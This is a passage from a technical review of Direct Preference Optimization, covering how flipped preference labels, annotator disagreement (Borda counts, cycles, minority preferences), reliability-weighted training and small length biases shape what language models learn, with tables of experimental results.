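Here r* is the true reward, and y⁺ is the answer with the higher true reward. A larger ω brings every mark closer to a coin toss. At any given ω, marks are swapped more often when the two answers have similar true rewards, as also happens with human annotators.

The theorem describes a simplified task with two groups of prompts and two possible one-token replies, such as "yes" and "no". "Yes" is the better reply to every prompt in one group, and "no" is the better reply to every prompt in the other. The model represents each prompt as an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and the embeddings in each group cluster around a central direction. The groups are well separated if the central directions are far apart and the embeddings cluster tightly. The parameter γ measures how tightly they cluster.

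The theorem says that if the central directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the share of new prompts for which the trained model prefers the wrong reply is at most:

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where c is a constant. This holds for flip rates up to:

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of training examples and O hides a constant. The second term shrinks as N grows, so with enough data the guarantee covers almost any flip rate below 50%.

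The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the tightness, which enters through the exponent. Im and Li take d = 4,096 as the embedding size of a model such as Llama. At that size, the exponential factor is about e^−82, effectively zero, when γ is 0.5, but it rises to about e^−1, or 0.37, when γ is 0.05, which makes the guarantee very weak.

The two groups can be thought of as clouds of points with a boundary between them. If a fraction ε of N marks are swapped, the correct marks outnumber the swapped ones by about (1 − 2ε)N, while random variation in the swaps grows only with the square root of N. With enough data, the boundary therefore points roughly the right way, though the swaps tilt it a little. A slightly tilted boundary still divides clouds that are tight and far apart, but it puts many points on the wrong side when the clouds nearly touch.

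More data can make up for poor separation, but the amount needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²). By this formula, a flip rate of 40% requires nine times as many examples as a rate of 20%, and 25 times as many as a rate of zero. Halving γ quadruples the number needed. For the uncertain model, Im and Li convert ω into an equivalent flip rate and obtain nearly the same guarantee.

The researchers tested the prediction by training three Llama models on datasets of statements that express a particular attitude. The embeddings of the positive and negative examples were similar in a dataset about a desire to remove safety precautions, and much further apart in one about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that can't communicate). The researchers swapped from 0 to 50% of the marks, in steps of five percentage points. Accuracy on the well-separated dataset held up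 until a large share of the marks were swapped and then fell steeply, while accuracy on the other dataset started falling much sooner, in a nearly straight line.

Separation also depended on the model. For the safety dataset, the distance between the average positive and negative embeddings was 3.3 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.1 in an 8-billion-parameter one and 7.2 in an instruction-tuned version of the larger model. The instruction-tuned model was the most robust to swaps and the smallest was the least. So the tolerable flip rate for a dataset depends on the model.

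The theorem covers only the early part of training, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. We can conclude little from it about a long run in which the model has begun to memorise individual marks. Im and Li measured how often the model ordered held-out pairs correctly, but a model that orders pairs well may still write poor answers.

### What happens to generated answers

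*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early systematic test with generated text. The researchers used DPO with a beta of 0.5 to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, on Reddit TL;DR summaries and the helpful part of Anthropic's data. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct marks. The researchers added noise to those marks before training, then used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO.

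Below a flip rate of 30%, each 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, but at 50%, where the marks are random, DPO left the model worse than it was before training. The win rate fell slowly and then quickly, like the accuracy curves that Im and Li found for well-separated data.

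Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random swaps, swaps concentrated on close pairs, and swaps caused by random errors in the reward scores. At equal swap rates, all three did similar harm. This is surprising because swapping a close pair should do less damage than swapping a clear one. There may still be differences too small for the experiment to detect. Raising beta did not reduce the harm and sometimes increased it, which fits the earlier point that beta sets no limit on the margin.

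The same reward model supplied the correct marks and judged the results, so the clean training data matched the judge's preferences exactly. Real marks never match a later judge that well. This exact match probably raised the scores at low noise and made the drop at higher noise look steeper.

Wang and colleagues used newer models and a separate judge. They trained two small models with plain DPO on the helpful part of HH-RLHF and on Reddit TL;DR. They then used GPT-5 to compare each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it had started from.

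| Model and dataset | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

Raising the share of swapped marks from 0 to 20% lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points, and raising it from 20% to 40% lowered it by another 8 to 11. The second drop was larger in every row, so the decline accelerates here too, though far less than in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. All four models still beat their starting points with 40% of marks swapped. Several corrected loss functions did better in the same tests (see the section on corrections).

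The original datasets already contain errors, so the true error rates are higher than the column headings. If a share e of the marks is already wrong, swapping a further share f at random brings the total to e + f(1 − 2e), which is less than e + f because some swaps correct existing errors. If 20% of the original marks were wrong, the three columns would represent error rates of 20%, 32% and 44%. The true starting rate is unknown, so these results can't show how DPO would perform on clean marks.

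Other experiments also find that swapped marks make DPO perform worse. Luo and colleagues report that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of swapped marks rises from 10% to 30%. *CompassDPO* (2026) finds a similar decline with safety data, which a later section covers. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a swap depended on features of the pair, and DPO was among the methods whose performance dropped most.

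### A study that found no effect

*The Paradox of Preference*, by Devanathan and colleagues, conflicts with these results. The paper, which appeared at a workshop for negative results, found no link between the share of swapped marks and the performance of DPO. The main experiments used the 5,240 Chatbot Arena pairs from a dataset called GAIR, with either the users' marks or marks from GPT-4 Turbo. The models were evaluated on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.75 before DPO.

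The paper's appendix reports the same test on two much larger datasets, UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs) and a 100,000-pair sample from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which draws on Reddit comments.

| Marks swapped | GAIR, human marks | GAIR, GPT-4 Turbo marks | UltraFeedback | SHP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.72 | 6.99 | 7.23 | 6.44 |
| 5% | 6.76 | 6.96 | 6.87 | 6.45 |
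| 25% | 6.73 | 7.01 | 6.69 | 6.27 |
| 50% | 6.70 | 7.08 | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| 75% | 6.58 | 6.98 | 5.93 | 5.66 |

The scores in the GAIR columns barely change, even at 75%, where most marks are reversed. If the model had learned anything from the marks that MT-Bench measures, reversing most of them should have lowered its score substantially. With GPT-4 Turbo marks, the model scored about 0.2 points above its starting point whether none or three-quarters of the marks were swapped, so the improvement didn't depend on which response each mark favored. With human marks, DPO produced no improvement on clean data, so swapping marks could not remove one.

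The two larger datasets show the usual pattern. The UltraFeedback score falls at every step, and with 25% of marks swapped it is below the model's score before DPO. (Another table in the appendix gives the flip rate for that row as 20%.) Some of the steep drop at 5% may be chance, since training on three-quarters of the unswapped UltraFeedback data gave a score of 7.42, about 0.2 higher than training on all of it. On SHP, even unswapped marks made the model worse than it was before DPO, so swapping them added to the harm rather than reducing a gain.

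The size of the dataset probably explains much of the contrast. With only 5,240 pairs, two or three epochs take fewer than 1,000 training steps, against at least 7,600 for UltraFeedback. That was still enough for the model to fit the GAIR marks almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.031, but it seems to have learned those particular pairs without much change to its answers on other questions. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, fitting the marks less closely also gave better answers. Using a beta of 0.00625 instead of 0.1 raised the final loss to 0.22 and the score on human marks from 6.72 to 7.18.

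The test may have missed some effects. GAIR contains few examples in several subjects that MT-Bench covers, including only 39 in science and technology. An average rating on 80 questions is also less sensitive than thousands of direct comparisons on the kind of prompt used in training. The null result is therefore good evidence that a small DPO run can leave a benchmark score unchanged regardless of the marks, but not that DPO tolerates swapped marks, and the appendix suggests that it doesn't.

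### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate records which answer was better but not by how much. If noisy training makes every answer somewhat worse but most still beat a weak opponent's, the win rate will hardly move. But it may fall sharply when small changes turn many narrow wins into losses.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback with three levels of noise and evaluated plain DPO in three ways.

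| Measure | No added swaps | 30% swapped | 60% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate, judged by a reward model | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Average reward | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4o mini | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |

Raising the flip rate from 0 to 30% accounts for only a fifth of the total fall in the win rate judged by the reward model, but nearly a third of the fall in average reward and almost half of the fall in the win rate judged by GPT-4o mini. A developer who saw only the first row might conclude that a 30% flip rate is nearly harmless.

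Win rates also depend on which answers the model's answers are compared with. Kim and colleagues used the chosen answers in the dataset, while Wang and colleagues used answers from the model before DPO. A win rate of 30% in one experiment and 85% in the other therefore doesn't mean that one model was much better.

Win rates are also weak evidence about memorisation, because Gao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues tested their models on prompts set aside for evaluation. A model could have learned to prefer the worse answer to thousands of training prompts and still do well on the evaluation prompts, much as the arithmetic models in *Reason to Rote* memorised wrong sums and still solved new problems correctly. To detect memorisation, researchers would have to track the swapped pairs separately during training and then check what the model writes for those prompts.

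## What DPO learns when annotators disagree

If a preference label was swapped at random, someone who found the swap could correct it. But if 60 out of 100 annotators prefer a blunt reply and 40 prefer a gentle one, no relabeling would satisfy everyone. The score DPO gives each answer then depends partly on what the annotators want and partly on how the developers put the pairs together.

### Three annotators and a cycle

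Suppose a user asks how to turn down a wedding invitation. Answer A is a short message to copy, B is detailed advice, and C is mostly sympathy. Three annotators rank them:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Each annotator is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, a term from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their preferences.

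Under Bradley–Terry, a two-to-one vote corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. If A scores 0.69 higher than B and B scores 0.69 higher than C, then A scores 1.39 higher than C. But matching the third vote requires C to score 0.69 higher than A, so no set of scores fits all three votes.

If the three pairs appear equally often, the loss is lowest when every answer has the same score. At the start of training, the first pair pushes A up and B down, the second pushes B up and C down, and the third pushes C up and A down. These pushes are equally strong, so they cancel, and the model stays at the reference model apart from small fluctuations from individual training steps.

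This balance depends on equal sampling. The table shows the best-fitting implicit rewards, centred on zero, when some pairs are more common than others.

| Pairs in the data | A | B | C | Fitted chance that A beats C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A–B twice as often as the others | +0.13 | −0.13 | 0 | 53% |
| No A–C pairs | +0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 80% |

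In the last row, the training data omit the comparison between A and C, so DPO infers it from the other two. At a beta of 0.1, it multiplies the odds of A over C by about a million, even though two out of three annotators prefer C. Missing pairs like this are normal, since a dataset such as UltraFeedback keeps only one pair per prompt.

### Pooled marks and the Borda count

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, worked out what DPO learns from the pooled marks of people with different preferences. They assume unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every answer its own score, and pairs whose two answers come independently from one pool. Let s(y, y′) be the share of annotators who prefer answer y to answer y′, and D(y′) the share of the pool that consists of y′. At the lowest loss, the implicit rewards r satisfy this equation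 for every answer y:

Σ D(y′) · σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = Σ D(y′) · s(y, y′)

Both sums run over all answers y′ in the pool. The right side is the average share of votes that y wins against an answer drawn from the pool. The left side is the average win rate the model predicts for y, and it is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. So answers that win a larger average share of votes get higher implicit rewards.

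This average is a form of the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already proved the result for reward models in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

If everyone shares the same rewards, the Borda order is also the order of those rewards. With mixed preferences it can differ from the order of average satisfaction, because the count records how often an answer wins and not by how much. It also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally large groups of annotators, who each choose according to Bradley–Terry with their own rewards:

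| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. When answer 3 makes up 2% of the pool and the other two share the rest equally, DPO also ranks answer 2 above answer 1. When answer 3's share rises to 4%, DPO ranks answer 1 above answer 2, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. Answer 1 does better against answer 3 than answer 2 does, so it gains when more of the comparisons are with answer 3.

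The reversal is real but very small. Answer 2 leads by about a tenth of a percentage point before the change, and answer 1 leads by less than a fiftieth of a point after it. At a beta of 0.1, the first lead would shift the odds between the two answers by about 4% and the second by less than 1%. Nobody would notice either shift. The effect is larger if all three answers are equally common. Answer 1 then leads by 1.7 points, and its odds against answer 2 roughly double.

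The paper's example of summaries is similar. One group gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second group reverses the values for long and short, and a third gives medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet DPO ranks medium first. This is because two of the three groups mildly prefer medium summaries to long ones, and two mildly prefer them to short ones. In each comparison, those mild preferences count for almost as much as the remaining group's strong preference.

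Here too the lead is small, at 0.3 percentage points, and DPO would raise the odds of a medium summary by only about 14%. The larger problem is that DPO fails to learn that long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones. At the same beta of 0.1, training on the average reward would make a long or a short summary about 28 times as likely as a medium one, relative to the reference model.

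A new answer that neither group likes best can have a much larger effect. Suppose the choices are answers 1 and 2 from the table and a new answer that both groups rate at 2. Answer 2 still has a higher average than answer 1, and it still wins a majority against each of the others, though only just against answer 1. But the first group prefers the new answer to answer 2, while both groups prefer answer 1 to the new answer. Answer 1 therefore has the higher Borda count, 0.62 compared with 0.55 for answer 2.

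How decisively annotators choose can also change DPO's ranking. When the three answers in the table are equally common, DPO ranks answer 1 first. If the annotators keep the same rewards but every difference in reward counts half as much in their choices, DPO ranks answer 2 above answer 1. Noise that depends on the size of the difference can therefore reverse the order of pooled preferences, whereas random swaps, as the last section explained, only shrink the margin on a single pair.

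Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens in real data, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option, then calculated Borda counts for different pools of options. Changing the pool could change the order of the options for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option for 136. Half of the questions that could change needed less than 23% of the pool to shift from some options to others.

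The 20% figure comes from survey options with estimated rewards, not chatbot answers, so it can't be applied directly to preference datasets. It does suggest that the Borda order is often stable, but that for a sizeable minority of questions the developer's choice of answers affects which one ranks first.

### What happens to minority preferences

Suppose 90% of annotators slightly prefer answer 2, giving it a reward of 1 against 0.5 for answer 1. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and give it a reward of −10. Answer 1 has the higher average reward, but answer 2 wins 56% of the votes, so DPO raises its probability relative to answer 1. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of answer 2 over answer 1 grow by a factor of about 11.

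The offended group can't prevent this by objecting more strongly. If its members had no preference, answer 2 would win 61% of the votes, and their strongest possible objection would lower that only to 56%.

DPO can also exaggerate a majority. Suppose the reference model writes blunt and gentle replies equally often, and the 60 annotators prefer a blunt reply while the other 40 prefer a gentle one. With a beta of 1, the trained model would match the vote, writing 60% blunt replies and 40% gentle ones. With a beta of 0.1, the same margin of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a blunt reply by 58, and fewer than 2% of replies are gentle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) calls the same problem in RLHF "preference collapse". It can happen even when the reward model represents the preferences correctly.

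Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices between answers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the students who need it. The company might not notice the problem, because the data don't show who made each choice and the pattern looks like a general preference.

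"Hidden context" is anything that affects an annotator's choice between responses but isn't in the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. If a developer merges the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF without labeling which part each comparison came from, the quality each annotator was judging becomes hidden context.

Their remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that annotators would probably disagree. When they trained it on the merged HH-RLHF data, it detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels for which part each pair came from. The method finds disagreements but doesn't settle them. Standard DPO has no equivalent because its implicit reward is a single number.

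The Borda result also means that annotators with strong views can gain influence by misreporting the comparisons that matter less to them. For example, someone who likes A best, B second and C least could mark C above B, which lowers B's count and helps A.

### How often cycles occur

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that scores can put the majority's choice ahead in every pair only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also show that, when at least three annotators rank the answers under a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. Since a prompt has practically unlimited possible answers, cycles probably exist for many prompts. But this doesn't establish how often the few answers collected for a prompt in a dataset form one.

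Random choices give two baselines for the measured cycle rates. If three annotators each rank three answers at random, their majority votes form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. If a single judge tosses a coin for each of the three pairs, a cycle appears 25% of the time.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two language models compare answers from sets of three chatbots, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo made inconsistent judgments on 4% of the instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21 to 23% regardless of the gap in quality, close to the rate expected from random choices. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't distinguish the answers and that its judgments instead reflected biases, such as one toward a particular position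 in the order of presentation.

For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Comparable rates for human annotators are hard to find, partly because most datasets don't include every pairwise comparison among three answers to the same prompt.

It is also unclear how many of these cycles reflect real preferences. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles improved results in several tasks, and took this as a sign that most cycles are noise. The improvement is weak evidence for this, because removing genuine cycles could also help a method that assigns one score per answer and so can't learn from them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that a model may switch between several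 coherent rankings when asked repeatedly, so that pooling its judgments produces a cycle, as with the three annotators above.

Researchers studying methods that can represent cyclic preferences often have to construct the cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both used UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They compared A with B on one quality, B with C on a second and C with A on a third. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* obtained test sets of only 216 to 363 cases. The constructed cycles show that changing the criterion can create a cycle, but not that annotators often create cycles this way.

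Cycles are therefore probably a smaller problem for DPO than pooled disagreement in general. All of the Borda examples above can occur without a cycle, and the Pell Grant and offensive-answer cases require only two answers.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

One way to handle disagreement is to work out which annotators to trust. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), for datasets in which several people labeled each pair of answers. The method assumes that every pair has a hidden true label: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie.

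RGPO first estimates the true labels and how often each annotator mistakes one label for another. It then uses these error rates to improve the label estimates, uses the improved labels to update the error rates, and repeats until both stabilize. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the correct label across the three possible true labels. RGPO drops pairs it classifies as ties.

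The researchers weight each remaining pair in the DPO loss according to how strongly the reliable annotators agree. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.5. If the annotators are equally reliable, a three-to-two vote gets about 0.51, so a disputed pair still has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

The RGPO experiments used MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and a collection of disputed pairs from HelpSteer2, with 11,824 comparisons. Plain DPO was trained on the same data, with each annotator's vote counted equally. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo.

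| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Plain DPO | DPO with RGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

RGPO improved on plain DPO by one to three points in every row, and three of the four gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult requests, RGPO raised three scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points but lowered the fourth by 1.1. On HelpSteer2, plain DPO made both models worse than before training, and Qwen still ended below its starting point when trained with RGPO.

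Most of the benefit seems to come from the new labels. For Llama on MultiPref, the new labels alone gave 37.5%, while the weights alone gave 35.8%, hardly better than plain DPO. Weighting directly by agreement score, so that a three-to-two vote counted for almost nothing, erased the gain. The researchers attribute this to weaker training overall.

The new labels also contain many more ties, up from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs than plain DPO. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out close or disputed pairs. When Huang and colleagues removed the pairs annotators felt least confident about, the win rate rose only to 36.1%. A stricter test would remove the same number of pairs as RGPO does, starting with the closest votes.

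The reliability scores for HelpSteer2 need particular caution because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. The researchers treated all annotations in the first slot as one person's, all those in the second slot as another's, and so on. The slots differed in their scoring patterns, but a slot's score is weak evidence of any individual annotator's reliability.

RGPO's main limitation is that it assumes a true label. This assumption works well for slips and careless marking, but an annotator who consistently wants something different from the majority will also appear unreliable. A low-income student who always prefers answers about the Pell Grant would lose influence under RGPO, even though those are the marks the company needs. Huang and colleagues reasonably describe the hidden label as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer, but the method still treats departures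 from that summary as errors.

Developers can also train on vote shares instead of a single winner. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways to do this. Conservative DPO aims for a margin that matches the share, and the other method reduces the influence of close votes. At a vote of 55% to 45%, the second method multiplies the margin by 0.1 inside the loss, which makes the updates much smaller. This prevents DPO from treating a narrow majority as unanimous. But a pair that nobody cares about can have the same vote share as one that divides people bitterly.

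### Which compromise DPO makes

A developer could reply that a single model for everybody has to compromise, and that the Borda count is a respectable way to do so. It favours answers that do well against many alternatives, and it uses every preference label. This is partly right, because the most obvious alternative, the average reward, can't be determined from ordinary preference data.

The example of the offensive answer shows why. Answer 2 won 56% of the votes, although the average reward favoured answer 1. Answer 2 would also have won 56% if every annotator had given it a reward 0.24 higher than answer 1. The two populations need opposite answers but produce identical anonymous votes, so a training method cannot distinguish them, however much data it has. Shirali and colleagues prove this in general.

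*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much this missing information can lower average satisfaction. It defines "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction any model could achieve to the average satisfaction the trained model achieves. Each annotator's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and a number k sets how reliably annotators pick the answer that satisfies them more. At k = 5, an annotator whose satisfaction is 1 with one answer and 0 with another picks the first 99.3% of the time.

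With one mark per annotator and many possible answers, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about k/2, or 2.5 at k = 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model whose answers win at least half the votes against any permitted alternative, achieves exactly this minimum. DPO's worst-case distortion is higher. Without any pull towards the reference model, it is at least about k when k is large, and at most 6.4 at k = 5.

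The pull towards the reference model makes DPO's worst case grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers. Most of the pairs in the data include answer c, which most people love but the reference model almost never writes. Nearly everyone prefers a to b, but a tiny minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does. Because most of the data on a and b comes from comparisons with c, DPO gives b a higher implicit reward than a. The model can't move far enough from the reference model to write c, so it writes b, which almost nobody wants.

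This case was constructed to be extreme, and real datasets are unlikely to be as bad. But its main condition is common, because developers often train on answers written by other models, which may be quite unlike what their own model would write. It is still an open question whether DPO does better when the answers come from the reference model itself. If the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, as in UltraFeedback, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

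Nash learning does not depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every pair has enough marks. Without a pull towards the reference model, it would give each answer in the three-annotator cycle a third of the probability. It can still neglect minorities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same voting rule to users' comparisons of chatbots on the LMArena website. With all votes pooled, the rule selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did much worse among users of some languages. Maximising the lowest win rate in any language group instead gave a mixture of four models. Protecting a minority in this way requires knowing which group each vote came from.

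Shirali and colleagues also find that information about annotators helps. Knowing that the same person marked two pairs is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. If every group marks every pair, a modified loss can learn the average reward, but only from pairs on which all groups agree. They prove that, with more than three groups, no loss of this kind can use pairs on which groups disagree.

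Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned with the modified loss on HH-RLHF pairs, ranked 71.7% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, against 67.4% with plain DPO. The training labels came from three simulated groups of annotators, which preferred long, short and medium texts. The simulation drew new labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, which would be hard to do with real annotators. Reward models trained on the same two kinds of data reached 93.9% and 89.6%, so most of DPO's errors in this test had some cause other than disagreement.

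DPO's compromise is therefore defensible when annotators differ mildly and the pairs cover the answers the model is likely to write. The compromise is poor when a few people have much more at stake than the rest, or when the pairs come from a very different model. A single model can sometimes give different people different answers. If the prompt says that a student comes from a low-income family, and annotators judge the answers with that student in mind, DPO can teach the model to mention the Pell Grant to the students who need it.

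## Why a slight preference for length produces much longer answers

Annotators who disagree about tone or content may still share a slight preference for longer answers. In the two human-labeled datasets that Park and colleagues used, the preferred answers are on average only a few tokens longer than the rejected ones.

| Dataset | Chosen, average (median) | Rejected, average (median) | Skew in averages | Standard deviation, chosen |
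| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) | 3.9 | 74.0 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) | 2.7 | 13.9 |

Models trained on these pairs with DPO nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long on average, and many of the answers were out of distribution in length.

### How quickly the answers grew

The researchers trained all 2.8 billion parameters of Pythia 2.8B, an open model, on each dataset with betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They then sampled 256 answers to evaluation prompts from each trained model. The DPO answers were much longer than both the chosen and the rejected answers, and they got longer as beta decreased.

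Most of the growth in length came early. In a two-epoch run on HH-RLHF with a beta of 0.1, the answers were almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked in that period, although the answers kept getting longer and the model kept moving away from the reference model afterwards. Park and colleagues suspect that the model quickly learns to write longer answers, which GPT-4 also favours, but fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

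*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar early peak in a larger Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. When trained on TL;DR with small betas, the model reached its best win rate after about a quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

"Twice as long" is only a rough guide. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on both datasets. Their models' answers averaged 250 tokens on HH-RLHF, more than three times the average chosen answer, and 54 tokens on TL;DR, about 1.4 times the average chosen summary. TL;DR has the larger skew toward length relative to the spread of its lengths, yet its summaries grew less.

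### How a small skew can double the length

A language model writes until it produces an end marker, so training can lengthen its answers by making that marker less likely at each point. Training on a pair with a longer chosen answer does this directly, by lowering the probability of the marker at the end of the shorter answer and raising the probability of the tokens that continue the longer one. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the gradient encourages verbosity when the chosen answers are systematically longer.

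This explains the direction of the change but not its size. Much of the size can come from beta, as a rough calculation from the dataset figures shows. Suppose that the marks reward every extra token by a small constant c. If the answers in a pair differ by Δ tokens, the longer one wins with probability σ(cΔ), so the chosen answer is longer by about cΔ²/2 on average. If the two lengths vary independently with variance V, the average of Δ² is 2V, and therefore:

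skew ≈ cV

The ideal model that DPO aims for multiplies the reference probability of an answer with L tokens by e^(cL/β), apart from the rescaling. When c/β is small, this raises the average length by about cV/β, provided that the reference model's own answers vary in length as much as those in the data. So:

increase in average length ≈ skew / β

At a beta of 0.1, TL;DR's skew of 2.7 tokens becomes an increase of 27 tokens. The rule works well for TL;DR because the lengths of its summaries cluster around their average. It underestimates the increase for HH-RLHF, where most replies are short but a few are very long, because the factor e^(cL/β) favours the longest replies most. The standard deviation of HH-RLHF reply lengths is close to their average, as in an exponential distribution. For that distribution, an average length of μ becomes 1 / (1/μ − c/β).

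The table gives the resulting averages, assuming that the reference model starts at the average length of the chosen answers.

| Beta | HH-RLHF, calculated length | TL;DR, calculated length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 90 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 186 | 65 |
| 0.05 | no finite average | 92 |

The preferences behind these figures are very small. In HH-RLHF, the constant c corresponds to choosing the longer of two answers 51.8% of the time when they differ by 100 tokens. At a beta of 0.1, this preference is enough to more than double the average length. At 0.05, the calculated answers would grow until they reached the developer's length cap.

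These figures are not predictions for a real training run, because the calculation assumes that the preference for length stays linear beyond the lengths in the data and that training reaches the ideal solution. Answers to the same prompt also tend to have similar lengths, so the same skew would imply a stronger preference for length. Still, the calculation shows that answers can double in length without a large bias in the marks.

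### Lengths that no pair covers

Park and colleagues explain the growth as extrapolation. They found little or no relationship between length and the implicit reward on answers from the dataset. On answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. They concluded that the bias appears mainly out of distribution, as it does in RLHF.

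The weak relationship on the dataset answers fits the calculation above. With the c calculated for HH-RLHF, an answer one standard deviation longer than average gains only about 0.05 in implicit reward. Other differences between answers would easily hide a gain this small, but it still shifts the average length because it affects every answer the model writes.

The strong relationship on the models' own answers is harder to interpret. When a trained model samples a token, the average log-ratio between its probability and the reference model's is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. The implicit reward adds up these log-ratios across the answer, so longer answers will tend to have higher rewards after almost any training that changes the model. A model that had only learned to write more formally could show the same pattern.

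The range of 30 to 46% includes models trained with a length penalty, which lengthened their answers much less than models trained without one. A strong correlation can therefore occur without much lengthening. Saying that the model exploits its implicit reward is also nearly circular, because the implicit reward only measures how the model's probabilities have changed.

The better evidence for extrapolation is that very different models can fit the same preference pairs equally well. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers to one prompt. A is preferred to B in one pair, B is preferred to A in another, and C appears in neither. The loss is lowest whenever the margin between A and B is zero. A model that writes A half the time and B the other half meets this condition, but so does a model that always writes C.

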